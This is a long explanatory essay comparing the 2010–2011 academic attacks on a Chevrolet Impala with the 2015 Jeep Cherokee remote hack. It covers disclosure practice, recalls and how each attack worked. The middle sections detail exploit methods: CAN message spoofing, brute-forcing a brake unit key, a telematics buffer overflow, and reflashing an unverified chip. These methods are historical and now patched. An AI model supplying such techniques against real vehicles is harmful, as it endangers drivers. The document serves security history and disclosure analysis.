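# Why the 2010–2011 academic car-hacking papers moved automakers less than the 2015 Jeep demonstration

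## The two demonstrations and the question they raise

In 2010 and 2011, computer scientists at the University of Washington and the University of California San Diego showed that an attacker could take over the computers of an ordinary sedan, first through a cable and then by telephone from any distance. The car was a 2009 Chevrolet Impala, made by General Motors (GM), but the researchers kept its name out of both papers. In July 2015, security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a 2014 Jeep Cherokee through its cellular connection while a magazine reporter drove it on a highway. They named the car, and its maker, Fiat Chrysler, recalled 1.4 million vehicles within days. GM took five years to issue a fix, according to the University of Washington's *UW CSE's and UCSD's original car hack far ahead of its time* (2015).

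The two attacks were of the same kind, and the university team published its version four years before the Jeep demonstration. Why did automakers respond faster to the later one? Researchers who find dangerous behaviour in AI systems now face similar choices about what to name, where to publish and how much to show.

### Where the two projects came from

The university project began with an advertisement for OnStar, GM's service for emergency calls and remote assistance. Tadayoshi Kohno, then finishing a doctorate in San Diego, and the computer scientist Stefan Savage saw it and began talking about what an attacker might do with the service's connection to the car, according to UC San Diego's *Computer Scientists Win Test of Time Award* (2020). They began serious work on the idea after Kohno moved to the University of Washington. SC Media's *‘Father of Car Hacking’ awarded for research* dates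 the start of the laboratory work to 2009.

The team of eleven bought two Impalas, one for each campus, according to UC San Diego's *Computer Scientists Honored for Pioneering Car Cybersecurity Work*. Two doctoral students, Karl Koscher in Washington and Stephen Checkoway in San Diego, led much of the technical work. Funding came from the National Science Foundation, the Air Force Office of Scientific Research and several fellowships. Savage later thanked the foundation for backing work "so speculative and off the beaten path", according to the University of Washington's *They were very unsure what to do with us* (2021).

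For their first paper, the researchers plugged their own equipment into the car, and critics replied that anyone with that access could simply cut the brake lines. Checkoway, McCoy and colleagues called this criticism justifiable in the second paper, *Comprehensive Experimental Analyses of Automotive Attack Surfaces*, and set out to answer it by finding ways to attack a car from outside.

Miller read both papers. He has a doctorate in mathematics and had spent five years as a hacker for the National Security Agency. "They had done everything, but they didn't release any details," he said in a talk that VentureBeat's *Before you sign up for a self-driving car* covered. He could not reproduce the work, and he could not tell whether the weakness lay in one model or in all cars. (He and Valasek guessed that the car was a Chevrolet Malibu, and were still guessing wrong in 2015.)

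In 2012 the two men won a grant from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The Independent's *Researchers hack cars to remotely control steering and brakes* reports that the grant was $80,000, and that Miller was then a security engineer at Twitter and Valasek was director of security intelligence at IOActive, a security consultancy. The grant came from a programme that offered small, quick contracts to people who were not the usual government contractors. DARPA's *Cyber Fast Track* reports 135 contracts from 550 proposals, nine in ten of them from applicants who had never worked with the government.

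They spent the money on a Toyota Prius and a Ford Escape, and learned to brake and steer them from a laptop wired into the car. KERA News' *With Smarter Cars, The Doors Are Open To Hacking Dangers* (2013) reported that Toyota and Ford responded that they still believed their cars were safe, because a driver would notice someone wiring in a computer. The university team had met the same objection three years before. In Scientific American's *Hack Attack on Car Controls Is a Credible Threat*, Miller said this dismissal led the pair to attempt a remote attack.

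They chose the target by comparing the designs of 20 models, and the Jeep Cherokee was among the three most hackable. They attacked Miller's own Jeep, which he once disabled by tampering with its dashboard computer. He called this "an expensive hobby", according to Cult of Mac.

The second project therefore depended on the first. Valasek and Miller (2015) explained in *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle* that their work on the Prius and the Escape took remote access for granted because the university team had already demonstrated it, and they thanked Koscher for his help. The university team's papers therefore deserve some of the credit for what followed the Jeep demonstration, even though they moved automakers less. By August 2025 both men worked for General Motors, according to the affiliation listed for their keynote, *Ten Years After the Jeep Hack* (Miller and Valasek,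 2025).

### The computers in a car

An electronic control unit (ECU) is a small computer that controls part of a car, such as the brakes, engine or locks. Checkoway and colleagues cited an estimate of up to 70 ECUs in a luxury car of the time. Carmakers once ran separate wires between each switch and the part it controlled, which added weight and cost as cars gained more functions. The CAN (Controller Area Network) bus, introduced in 1986, replaced much of that wiring with a shared pair of wires that ECUs use to send each other messages.

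Every message on the bus reaches every unit on it, and CAN gives the receiving unit no way to check who sent the message, as Miller explained in The Christian Science Monitor's *A hacker's guide to fixing automotive cybersecurity*. In automatic parking, for example, the parking unit steers the car by sending messages to the power-steering unit. An attacker who controls a different unit on the same bus, such as the radio, can send messages of the same form, and nothing in the CAN design marks them as false. This is why control of one minor unit can lead to control of the brakes. Makers can build checks into individual units, and most of the Jeep's units ignored diagnostic commands once the car was moving faster than about 5 to 10 miles per hour.

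Three components are the main entry points for an attacker. The OBD-II port is the diagnostic socket under the dashboard, which US rules require and mechanics use. It gives direct access to the car's internal networks, and the 2010 attack used it. The telematics unit, OnStar in the Impala, links the car to the cellular network. The head unit is the dashboard radio and screen computer, which Fiat Chrysler sold as Uconnect. The Jeep's head unit had a built-in cellular modem, so it also kept the car online.

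Carmakers have ordinary reasons to put a radio on the same network as the engine. For example, drivers like the volume to rise with the car's speed, which requires speed data. The Jeep's head unit was connected to both of the car's CAN buses, one for the brakes, steering and engine and the other mostly for comfort functions such as heated seats.

An exploit is a working method of using a software flaw to take control of a device. Remote compromise means taking control of a car's computers without touching the car. Both teams achieved remote compromise, but in different ways.

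### Disclosure and recalls

A researcher who finds a flaw in a product has to decide whom to tell, and when. Private disclosure means telling the maker, and perhaps the regulator, without telling the public which product has the flaw. Coordinated disclosure means telling the maker first and publishing later, usually on a date the maker knows. Full disclosure means publishing everything another person would need to repeat the attack, in its strictest form without waiting for a repair.

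The university team identified the car and shared the details privately with GM and government officials. Its published papers said only that a "moderately priced sedan" was vulnerable and described the general routes of attack. Kohno said the team withheld the name because the weakness was industry-wide, not specific to one manufacturer.

Miller and Valasek began with coordinated disclosure. They told Fiat Chrysler of a flaw in October 2014, and in March 2015 they told the company they would present their findings that August. In August they also released the technical details, so the process ended close to full disclosure. The company still objected. Its spokesman said in Claims Journal's *Fiat Chrysler Didn’t Notify Regulators About Hack Risk for 18 Months* (2015) that it opposed "irresponsible disclosure" of how-to information that could help criminals.

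In a US recall, the manufacturer must notify owners of a safety defect and fix it for free. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) oversees recalls and can investigate a suspected defect, order a recall if the manufacturer refuses one, and seek civil penalties. Most recalls are voluntary in that the manufacturer declares the defect itself, though often NHTSA is already asking questions.

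Fiat Chrysler's case shows the difference between a recall and a lesser remedy. According to a chronology that its American arm filed with NHTSA (FCA US, 2015), a company committee approved free software updates under an extended warranty on 14 July 2015. The next day the company told the agency that it planned to issue a service bulletin, which is a repair notice for dealers, and to write to customers. On 23 July, after the Jeep story had become public, the same committee chose a safety recall. The software would have been free to owners either way, but the recall legally required the company to notify them and provide the repair under NHTSA's oversight.

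Owners of the recalled Jeep could install the new software themselves from a USB stick, without visiting a dealer. They could not get it over the air, meaning through the car's own wireless connection. Fox News' *Is OnStar still susceptible to remote hack attacks* called the Jeep recall the first to result from hacking.

That same summer, NHTSA also imposed a $105 million penalty on Fiat Chrysler, then the agency's largest ever, and ordered the company to buy back some defective vehicles and submit to federal oversight. These actions concerned 23 earlier recalls unrelated to hacking.

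### What "moved automakers" could mean

People who say that one demonstration moved the industry and the other did not may have different results in mind, four of which are worth distinguishing.

- Repair of the cars already sold: the flaw disappears from vehicles that people are driving. Fiat Chrysler acted within days of the publicity, and GM over years.
- Change inside the company: new staff, procedures and authority. GM set up a product security division under a vice president, and UC San Diego credits the university papers for it.
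- Change across the industry: shared engineering standards, such as those of the Society of Automotive Engineers, and the Auto-ISAC, a body through which makers exchange information about threats.
- New rules: laws or regulations that bind makers. A bill in Congress falls short of this, and so does the cybersecurity unit that NHTSA created after having had, by the University of Washington's account, nobody on staff with expertise in computer security.

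The Jeep demonstration was plainly ahead on repair, but the other three points are open to dispute. Savage said in 2020 that no automaker had treated security as a critical function when his team arrived, and that "all of that changed remarkably quickly as a result of our work". If he is right, the papers moved the industry a good deal, but out of public view. However, his remark comes from a university's award announcement and includes no dates that would separate the effect of the papers from that of the Jeep recall.

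Miller gives the opposite account, and his own reputation is at stake in it. *Automotive Security* (McLellan, 2016), a write-up of one of his talks, reported his argument that the academics published without details and were "largely ignored", that Fiat Chrysler did nothing visible for nine months, and that the recall came within a week of the magazine story. Autoblog (2015) similarly complained in a July opinion piece that automakers had ignored earlier results when researchers withheld details.

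The usual explanation combines three causes. The university team withheld the car's make and model, so no Impala owner had reason to complain to GM. It published at academic conferences, which few drivers or legislators follow. Its work put nobody in visible danger, whereas the Jeep story described a man losing power on a highway. Each cause is plausible, but the two cases also differ in the company involved, the year, how the flaws were repaired and the regulator's mood, so comparing them cannot show which difference explains the automakers' responses.

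Some facts fit the explanation badly. The New York Times, New Scientist and Popular Mechanics all covered the 2010 paper, according to the University of Washington's *Experimental Security Analysis of a Modern Automobile* (2010), so publishing in an academic venue did not keep it obscure. Miller and Valasek named Toyota and Ford in 2013, published the exact messages they had used and appeared on national television, and neither company conceded a problem. The university team may also have softened its message. UC San Diego's *Experimental Security Analysis of a Modern Automobile* (2010) told car owners that they "should not be overly concerned at this time", while asking the industry to treat the work as a wake-up call. Yet Savage, in the 2016 talk *Modern Automotive Vulnerabilities*, held that different approaches to disclosure had helped drive the response of industry and government.

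### Events from 2010 to 2015

- 19 May 2010: the university team presents its first paper at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in Oakland, California.
- 3–4 March 2011: a National Academy of Sciences committee on unintended acceleration meets; the team had written an early version of its second paper for it, according to the Center for Automotive Embedded Systems Security, the two universities' joint project.
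- 10–12 August 2011: the team presents the second paper, on remote compromise, at the USENIX Security Symposium.
- September 2012: Miller and Valasek receive their first DARPA grant for car research.
- July 2013: they publicise their wired attacks on the Prius and the Escape.
- January 2014: an outside security test alerts Fiat Chrysler to a potential vulnerability in its radios.
- August 2014: Miller and Valasek list the Jeep Cherokee among the most hackable cars, and Chrysler promises to "endeavor to verify these claims", as Insurance Journal's *Cyber Pros Say Some Cars More ‘Hackable’ Than Others* (2014) reports.
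- October 2014: they tell Fiat Chrysler about the first flaw they have found in the Jeep.
- February 2015: the television programme *60 Minutes* shows the university team's OnStar attack.
- 16 July 2015: Fiat Chrysler releases a software patch.
- 21 July 2015: the story of the Jeep on the highway appears. On the same day Senators Ed Markey and Richard Blumenthal introduce a bill on vehicle cybersecurity, according to Insurance Journal's *Staged Hacking Shows Vulnerability of Connected Vehicles* (2015).
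- 23 July 2015: Fiat Chrysler decides on a recall, and by its account the cellular carrier, Sprint, finishes blocking the remote route into the cars. Valasek and Miller date the block to 24 July.
- 24 July 2015: the recall of 1.4 million vehicles becomes public.
- August 2015: Miller and Valasek present the full technical account of the attack.

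## How the two remote attacks worked

To attack a car remotely, an attacker must first get a program running on one of the car's computers from outside, and then use it to send messages that the brakes or engine will act on. The university team worked on the messages first and remote access second.

### Wired tests on the bench, on stands and on a runway

*Securing Embedded Systems*, Koscher's 2014 doctoral thesis, reprints the account of the 2010 experiments. The team first removed individual control units from the car, powered them on a laboratory bench and exchanged messages with them. It then raised the whole car on jack stands, plugged a laptop into the OBD-II port and ran the wheels at about 40 mph. The final tests took place on the runway of a disused airport in Blaine, Washington. One researcher, wearing a helmet, drove the test car while three others kept level in a second car on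 a parallel service road. One of the three drove, one filmed, and one sent commands over a wireless link to the laptop in the test car. The test driver had a cord that would unplug the laptop and let the car recover within seconds if anything went wrong, but never had to pull it.

To learn which messages did what, the researchers recorded the traffic on the bus while they worked the car's controls, then sent the same messages themselves. This let them control the radio, much of the dashboard and the locks, but not the brakes. *Exploring Controller Area Networks* (Foster and Koscher, 2015) explains that no ordinary message lets one unit switch off the brakes completely. Mechanics' equipment can do it through diagnostic functions meant for testing, so the team sent these functions random data and watched what the car did. One random message locked the front left brake so firmly that restarting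 the car and disconnecting the battery did not free it. The researchers had to keep sending random messages until one released it.

By the end, the team could control most of what a driver sees and touches. They put their own text on the dashboard display, showed a false speed, turned up the radio and stopped the driver from turning it down. They sounded the horn, ran the wipers and locked the doors. They could also stop the engine and keep it from restarting. One program ran a 60-second countdown on the dashboard, with clicks that sped up, then killed the engine and disabled the electronic door release. Another switched off every light on the car, including the brake lights and dashboard, once the car reached 40 mph. The team had time to repeat only some of its attacks on the runway, at speeds of up to 40 mph, and most of those worked as they had on the stands.

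With the car on stands, the brake unit accepted the team's commands even when the wheels were spinning at 40 mph, but on the runway it rejected them above 5 mph unless the sender had first unlocked it with a digital key. Koscher attributes this difference to the rear wheels, which stood still on the stands while the front wheels turned.

The lock was weak because its key had only 16 bits, or 65,536 possible values. The unit allowed one guess every 10 seconds, so a program on the bus could try them all in just over seven and a half days. The team removed the brake unit from one car, restarted it after every two guesses to save time, and found the key in about a day and a half. With the unit unlocked, the researchers released the brakes of the moving car, and the driver could not engage them however hard he or she pressed the pedal. The driver knew this would happen, but Koscher still calls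 it "a frightening experience for our driver". Another message locked the brakes unevenly. Koscher does not give the speed of each brake test but says the uneven locking could have been dangerous at higher speeds, so the team presumably tested it at a modest speed.

The carmaker's own engineering standard required control units to reject a command to stop communicating if obeying it would be unsafe, such as in a moving car. It also required the engine unit to refuse new software while the engine was running. In the tests, the units accepted the command to stop communicating while the car was moving. The engine unit also entered its reprogramming mode at speed, which stopped the engine.

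The standard also treated the bus for the brakes and engine as more trusted than the bus for the radio and locks. The telematics unit was connected to both, and it accepted new software from the less trusted bus without a working password check. Once the researchers had rewritten its software, it relayed their messages to the brake and engine bus. Anyone who controlled the telematics unit, which had its own telephone number, could therefore control the car.

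### Ways in from outside

For the 2011 paper, Checkoway and colleagues sorted the possible ways in by how near the attacker had to come.

- Indirect physical access: the attacker never touches the car, but something the attacker has tampered with does, such as a CD or a garage's diagnostic tool.
- Short-range wireless access: the attacker places a transmitter within roughly 5 to 300 metres and uses a signal such as Bluetooth, keyless entry or the tyre-pressure sensors.
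- Long-range wireless access: the attacker works from more than a kilometre away, through broadcasts such as satellite radio or through the cellular link. The cellular link is the more useful, because it works at any distance and can single out one car.

The team tried at least one route in each class and counted only attacks that gave it complete control of the car. In the table of results, "scale" is the team's rough judgement of how many cars one attack could reach, and "effort" is the work needed to develop the attack.

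| Class | Route | Would anyone notice? | Scale | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect physical | CD that replaces the radio's software | Yes | Small | Medium |
| Indirect physical | Doctored music file on a CD | Yes, as a faulty disc | Medium | Medium to high |
| Indirect physical | Connecting to a garage's diagnostic device | No | Small | Low |
| Indirect physical | Infecting the diagnostic device itself | No | Viral | Low |
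| Short-range | Bluetooth, through the driver's infected phone | No | Large | Low to medium |
| Short-range | Bluetooth, by guessing the car's PIN | No | Small | Low to medium |
| Long-range | Phone call from a laptop | No | Large | Medium to high |
| Long-range | Phone call with a recorded sound | No | Large | Medium to high |

The doctored music file played perfectly on a computer, but in the car it also sent messages the team had chosen to the CAN bus. The diagnostic device was a paperback-sized box that mechanics plug into the OBD-II port. The team wrote a program that spread by itself from one box to the next, and an infected box would infect each car a mechanic connected to it.

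The Bluetooth attack worked by guessing the car's PIN. The car responded to pairing requests even when nobody inside had asked it to pair, so a laptop could try eight or nine PINs a minute. Finding the right one took about 13.5 hours in one trial, 12.5 hours in another and 15 minutes in a third. The car had to be running the whole time, which makes any one car a poor target. But if a thousand such cars left a parking garage in a day, the team expected to guess one car's PIN within a minute.

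### The telephone attack

The telematics unit made and received ordinary voice calls. Voice coverage reached places that mobile data did not, so the maker sent its most important data, such as crash reports, as sound over voice calls, using software that worked like an old telephone modem. Working out how this software encoded data as tones was among the hardest parts of the project. Once the researchers had written their own version of the software on a laptop, they could dial the car and exchange data with it. The car gave its occupants no sign of a call that carried only data.

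The modem software accepted messages of up to 1,024 bytes, but the program that received them was written for messages of no more than about 100, presumably because genuine commands were always shorter. A longer message spilled into neighbouring memory, and an attacker who chose the excess carefully could make the unit run the attacker's own instructions. This buffer overflow happened before the unit checked who was calling, so in principle the attacker needed no password.

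In practice, the unit hung up before the message could finish arriving. The overflow required over 300 bytes, which took at least 14 seconds to send at the modem's rate of about 21 bytes a second, and the unit disconnected any caller that had not proved its identity within 12 seconds. The researchers had found other overflows that needed slightly shorter messages, but they decided to attack the identity check.

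That check worked by challenge and response. The unit sent the caller a random number, and the maker's call centre combined it with a secret key to work out the right reply. Because of a fault in the program that checked the replies, the unit accepted a wrong reply of a particular form for about one random number in 256. An attacker could therefore keep calling and sending a reply of that form until the unit accepted it.

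Checkoway and colleagues give the average number of calls needed as 128, and Koscher repeats the figure. It depends on an assumption that neither work states. If each call drew an independent random number, the average would be 256 calls, and the attacker would have only a 39 per cent chance of succeeding within 128. An average of about 128 is correct if every 256th number lets the attacker in and the attacker starts at a random point in the sequence. The wait is then equally likely to be anything from 1 to 256 calls, which averages 128.5.

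There is some support for the lower figure, because the unit's number generator began from the same constant at every startup, so its numbers followed a fixed order. But neither work shows that the useful numbers were evenly spaced in that order. The difference matters little to an attacker. If each failed call lasts the full 12 seconds, 128 calls take about 26 minutes and 256 take about 51, not counting the time to connect, and a laptop can do the dialling. The car had to be switched on, because when it was off, the unit could restart between calls and generate the same number each time.

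After a successful reply, the laptop raised the time limit from 12 seconds to 60, called again and sent the overflow. The unit then fetched the rest of the attackers' program from the internet over its own data connection. The attack also worked when the team recorded it as an audio file, dialled the car by hand from an office phone and played the file into the mouthpiece from an iPod.

The program it installed joined an internet chat channel and carried out commands posted there. To test this, the team took over two cars more than 1,000 miles apart and had both respond to a single command. For safety, the command only made their audio systems chime. In other tests, the team published a car's position on Twitter and recorded conversation in the cabin. It also staged a theft by remotely unlocking the car's doors and starting its engine for an accomplice who had no key. The accomplice drove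 it only forwards and backwards because the team did not want to break the steering lock.

The team inferred from two separate results that a caller could disable a car's brakes while someone was driving it. The wired tests in the 2010 paper had shown what messages on the bus could do, and the phone call in the 2011 paper gave control of a unit on that bus. The inference is strong because both projects used the same model of car. However, the 2011 paper does not describe a caller disabling the brakes while someone drove, so a sceptical reader had to combine the two papers to reach that conclusion.

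### From Sprint's network to the Jeep's brakes

Valasek and Miller had an easier way in. Programs on the Jeep's head unit passed requests to one another through an internal messaging service. The head unit also left this service open to its network connections without a password, and the service would run any command it was sent. They described running their own code on the head unit as trivial.

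Miller and Valasek first reached the Jeep's open service through the car's Wi-Fi hotspot, which had a range of about 32 metres and cost owners $34.99 a month. To connect from farther away, they bought miniature cell towers, which carriers supply to customers with poor reception, because they assumed that Sprint blocked direct connections between devices on its network. Sprint allowed them, so Valasek could reach the Jeep in St. Louis from Pittsburgh, as could anyone using a Sprint device in the country. They told Fiat Chrysler about the cellular route in May 2015, seven months after they had reported the open service.

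Taking over the Jeep's head unit let Miller and Valasek control the radio and climate control and read the car's position, but they could not yet control the brakes because the unit's main processor could not send messages on the CAN bus. A second chip in the unit could send them, and the main processor could load new software onto that chip, a function meant for updates. The chip did not check where the software came from, so they replaced its software with a version that would send any message they chose. Miller (2019), in *Lessons Learned from Hacking a Car*, regards this missing check as the most important failure. He doubts that they would have continued if the chip had verified its software, in which case they would have shown only that they could take over the head unit. He adds that they attacked the Jeep hundreds of times and that it never reported a problem to Chrysler.

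The attacks on the Jeep's engine and brakes used diagnostic functions, as the university team's attacks had. One stopped the engine, and the other ran a routine for bleeding the brakes, during which the pedal does nothing. Both worked only below about 5 to 10 mph, the Jeep's cut-off for such commands.

Valasek and Miller could also control the steering, which was new, by imitating the messages that the Jeep's parking unit sends to steer the car. In the Toyota Prius they had attacked earlier, a unit that received conflicting messages acted on whichever came more often. The Jeep instead switched parking assistance off when messages conflicted, so they first silenced the real parking unit with a diagnostic command, which again limited the attack to low speed. They put little effort into these physical effects because their aim was to prove remote entry.

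*Motor Vehicles Increasingly Vulnerable to Remote Exploits*, a public warning from the FBI and NHTSA, sorts the effects the same way. It lists engine shutdown, disabled brakes and steering under low speeds of 5 to 10 mph, and door locks, turn signals, the tachometer, the radio, climate control and GPS under any speed. This doesn't explain how the Jeep lost power in traffic during the highway drive. Fowler (2016), in the Associated Press report *Jeep hackers back at Black Hat with new and scarier method*, says the pair killed the engine on a highway. But the engine shutdown in their own paper works only at low speed, and no other effect they document there would cut power to a fast-moving car. The highway power loss, the best-known moment of the Jeep attack, presumably relied on some other function.

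The two men gained control of the brakes and steering at speed a year later. In August 2016 they showed video of the same Jeep turning hard enough at speed to leave skid marks, and in another turn ending up in a ditch beside a cornfield. They had studied why the car rejected such commands above 5 mph and found a way around it. SecurityWeek reported that this method required physical access to the car. Fiat Chrysler said its repairs ruled out a remote version, which the pair disputed, according to Fowler. In his 2019 article Miller writes of "steering and braking at speed" without separating the two years, so a reader could easily overestimate what the 2015 attack did.

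### Counting the vulnerable cars

To estimate how many cars were vulnerable, Valasek and Miller scanned Sprint's network for the open service and recorded the identification number of each car that responded, without breaking into any of them. In one session they found 2,695 vehicles and 21 duplicates.

Biologists use repeats of this kind to count fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back and catch a second batch. If a tenth of the second batch carries marks, the first batch was about a tenth of the lake. Few repeats therefore mean a large population. In the version that the pair used, with *K* animals in the first catch, *n* in the second and *k* of those already marked, the estimate is

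N ≈ (K − 1)(n − 1) / (k − 2)

They entered 2,695 for both catches and 21 for the repeats, which gives 2,694 × 2,694 / 19, or about 381,980. The standard error was 89,393, so they put the number of vulnerable cars between 292,000 and 471,000.

The recall covered 1,416,903 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2017). That is 3.7 times the estimate and more than eleven standard errors above it, too large a gap for sampling error to explain. Part of the gap may come from counting different things, since the recall included every vehicle that might have the flaw. The method also assumes that every car is equally likely to be found, but a scan finds only cars that are switched on. It finds cars that are on the road all day repeatedly and misses those in garages, which lowers the estimate.

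The mark-and-recapture formula requires two separate samples, but Miller and Valasek appear to have used a single scanning session as both. If the 2,695 sightings are instead treated as one series of random draws, they contain about 3.6 million possible pairs, and the 21 matches among them imply a population of only about 173,000 vehicles. Miller and Valasek admitted that their scan did not quite fit the model and added that Fiat Chrysler knew the real figure. The scan was good evidence that strangers could reach a great many cars, though it did not provide a reliable count.

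### How far the attacks were alike

*Fiat Chrysler Automobiles UConnect allows a vehicle to be remotely controlled* (2015), the CERT Coordination Center's entry on the Jeep flaw in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes the 2011 paper as documenting "similar research". Foster and Koscher also cite the two attacks together as ways to gain complete access to a car's CAN buses.

The two attacks were broadly similar. Both came in over the cellular network, took over the unit that handled the connection, and used it to send the car's other units messages they could not distinguish from real ones. Both compromised units ran the same operating system, QNX.

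The flaws also had a similar origin. Checkoway and colleagues found that nearly all the flaws they found arose where software from different companies interacted, and they learned that carmakers often could not see the source code of the parts they bought. The Jeep fits that pattern because Harman, a supplier, made a head unit with an open service and Sprint ran a network that let strangers reach it, and either flaw would have done less harm alone.

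| | Impala, 2010–2011 | Jeep Cherokee, 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Way in | Repeated phone calls to the telematics unit | One connection to an open service on the head unit |
| Reach | Any distance, by telephone | Anywhere in the US, from a device on Sprint's network |
| Cars affected | One model, with 100,000 to 200,000 built that year; others untested | 1.4 million recalled, across more than a dozen models |
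| Brakes | Disabled or unevenly locked above 5 mph, in wired tests | Disabled, only below about 5 to 10 mph |
| Steering | None | Wheel turned, only below about 5 to 10 mph |
| Engine | Stopped at up to 40 mph, in wired tests | Stopped, only at low speed |

The earlier attack was stronger in at least one respect. Both cars had a safeguard that blocked dangerous diagnostic commands above a walking or jogging pace. The university team got past it in 2010 and disabled the brakes of a moving car. Miller and Valasek did not get past it until 2016, and then with physical access. The brakes therefore don't support the argument that automakers responded faster to the Jeep hack because it was more dangerous, though they are probably what most drivers would worry about first.

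The argument is stronger for steering, which the university team never controlled. In 2011 Checkoway and colleagues listed steering among the last functions not yet under computer control in most cars. Self-parking systems introduced computer-controlled steering within a few years.

The Jeep attack was easier to carry out and could reach more cars. An attacker on the Impala had to learn an obscure modem code and then call a running car perhaps a hundred times or more, while an attacker on the Jeep needed only a Sprint connection and a scan to find targets. Valasek and Miller pointed out that an infected car could scan for others and pass the attack on, though they did not build such a program and asked readers not to.

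The numbers differ partly because the teams set out to measure different things. The scan and the recall provided figures for how many Fiat Chrysler vehicles shared the Jeep's weakness. Checkoway and colleagues tested two cars of one model and said they could not judge how many of the maker's other models shared the flaws. They did see significant evidence that some attacks would carry over, because manufacturers build many models on a few common platforms.

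## What automakers and regulators did after each

GM began repairing its cars about eight months before the Jeep story appeared, and Fiat Chrysler released its patch five days before, so news coverage of the Jeep started neither repair. The coverage did get Fiat Chrysler's repair to owners faster, and it put the regulator in charge of checking the result.

### GM's repair of OnStar

The university team approached the industry before it published its first paper in May 2010, according to UC San Diego. SC Media's *Five years later, GM patches OnStar flaw that allowed remote control* reports that the team told GM and NHTSA about the flaw that year. The flaw affected many vehicles besides the Impala, because GM had fitted the same generation of OnStar unit to millions of them.

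GM began in 2011 by working with the cellular carrier Verizon to block OnStar units from connecting to any internet address except GM's own servers, according to Softpedia's *2009 Chevy Impala owners will be very surprised*. This should have helped, because the telephone attack needed the unit to download a program from the internet. The block failed, and Softpedia doesn't explain why. GM also changed the software in later models and tried to refuse calls from unauthorised numbers, according to the security company Bitdefender, but the researchers could still reach vulnerable cars.

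GM finally fixed the flaw with an over-the-air update, although it had not designed the cars to receive updates that way. SC Media says the update began in November 2014, Business Insider's *It took GM 5 years to fix a vulnerability* describes a complete fix in late 2014, and Softpedia puts the update in early 2015. These outlets were all retelling the same magazine story, so they count as one source, and much of that story's account of the repair came from GM.

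GM was vaguer earlier in 2015. After *60 Minutes* showed the attack in February, GM identified the disguised car as a 2009 Impala with an older version of OnStar. A spokeswoman said GM had found a fix but could not confirm that GM had installed it, according to Fox News' *GM working to close OnStar security hole dug up by DARPA*. She said newer versions were not at risk from this type of attack. GM was not sure whether DARPA, which ran the demonstration, had altered the car's software. A DARPA official told Fox News that the system was unmodified, that the attack used a public cellular network, and that the demonstration was filmed only weeks before the broadcast. If so, at least one Impala was still vulnerable after the update had begun.

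Fox News asked again in July, after the Jeep recall. GM replied that the vulnerabilities "have been, and continue to be, addressed" and did not respond when asked whether this meant the repair was unfinished. If GM had finished in 2014, it would have had good reason to say so. The November 2014 start is plausible, but when GM finished remains uncertain.

GM issued no recall, and Fox News found no service bulletin for the 2009 Impala that addressed the flaw. Automakers can fix a flaw without a recall, as BMW had just done by sending a security fix over the air to 2.2 million cars. But a recall would have required GM to report to NHTSA how many vehicles it had repaired. Without one, the public has no count of the Impalas that received the update.

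Jeff Massimilla, GM's chief product cybersecurity officer, explained the delay by saying that five years earlier the organisation was "not structured optimally" to deal with the problem. The University of Washington's computer science department blamed a lack of preparation across the industry more than negligence. These accounts explain a slow start better than a delay of four and a half years. Fox News reported that dealers could install newer versions of OnStar, so GM may have had another way to repair the cars while it worked on a remote fix. Repairs at dealers would have cost money and revealed to owners that their cars were vulnerable.

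### What Fiat Chrysler knew, and when

In January 2014, an outside company's security test found the open network port through which the Jeep's radio accepted commands, according to the chronology that FCA US filed under recall 15V-461. The radio's firewall also let outside devices connect by default. The supplier, Harman, immediately began work on improvements. Fiat Chrysler and Harman therefore both knew of the open port nine months before Miller and Valasek first reported it, and eighteen months before any owner was offered a repair.

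The companies repaired new cars first. In July 2014 they closed the port on 2015 models coming off the production line, and they made further changes in January and July 2015. Owners of 2013 and 2014 models had to wait until July 2015, when Fiat Chrysler combined all the changes into one update.

The chronology does not show whether anyone at Fiat Chrysler understood in 2014 that a stranger could reach the port through Sprint's network, and not only from nearby over Wi-Fi, which is the point that matters most for judging this delay. It also omits the researchers' own notices. Valasek and Miller list one in October 2014 about the open service, one in March 2015 reporting that an attacker could reprogram the chip that sends messages on the CAN bus, and one in May 2015 about the cellular route.

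The public record does not show whether Fiat Chrysler learned of the cellular route from the January 2014 test or only in May 2015. If it learned in May 2015, it released a patch within about two months, which is quick for a carmaker. If it learned from the earlier test, it left hundreds of thousands of cars vulnerable to remote attack for a year and a half.

ICS-CERT's *Harman-Kardon Uconnect Vulnerability*, a US government security advisory, describes nearly nine months of coordination between the researchers and the company before publication. The researchers also tested the finished patch and confirmed that it worked.

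### Ten days in July 2015

Fiat Chrysler released its patch on 16 July. NHTSA received the researchers' written report on 20 July, according to the agency's *ODI Resume* (2015), the record of an inquiry it opened that week. On 21 July, the magazine story appeared and NHTSA's defects office asked the company for a recall.

Sprint tested a block on the open port in one market on 22 July and extended it nationwide on 23 July. FCA US's committee chose a recall that same day, but decided that the vulnerability was not a safety defect under the law and described the recall as "an abundance of caution". FCA US's *Statement* (2015) announced the recall on 24 July and reminded readers that unauthorised remote manipulation of a car is a crime.

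By FCA US's own dates, Sprint had not yet tested the closure of the cellular route when NHTSA asked for the recall. This contradicts the company's statement that the closure had already removed all known long-range risk by then, and it means the recall was less redundant than that statement suggests.

Sprint's block did more for safety than anything else in those ten days. It protected every affected car at once, whether or not the owner had heard the news. It even protected some Jeep Renegades that Fiat Chrysler did not yet know were vulnerable. The company found the problem in those cars on 3 August and recalled 7,810 of them separately.

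Sprint's block is also the best evidence that publicity made a company act faster. Fiat Chrysler had known about the cellular route since May at the latest, and Sprint closed it within two days of the story. Engineers may have been preparing the change beforehand, since the chronology gives only the dates of the test and the rollout, but it doesn't show either company hurrying before 21 July.

Closing one port was enough to keep remote attackers out of the Jeep. GM's network block had failed four years earlier, perhaps partly because the attack on the Impala began with a voice call, which blocking internet addresses did not stop.

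After Sprint's change, an attacker had to be near the car, either within Wi-Fi range or using a miniature cell tower. Fiat Chrysler told NHTSA that the Wi-Fi risk applied only to the roughly 3 per cent of owners who subscribed to the car's hotspot. The company began notifying owners under the recall on 25 August. By the time it mailed them USB sticks with the new software, Sprint's change had already removed most of the danger.

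### How many cars the recall reached

Fiat Chrysler's reports to the regulator, collected in NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017), show the repairs building up over two years.

| Date of report | Vehicles counted as remedied | Share of those recalled |
|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | 537,305 | 38% |
| January 2016 | 967,732 | 68% |
| April 2016 | 1,058,533 | 75% |
| July 2016 | 1,134,759 | 80% |
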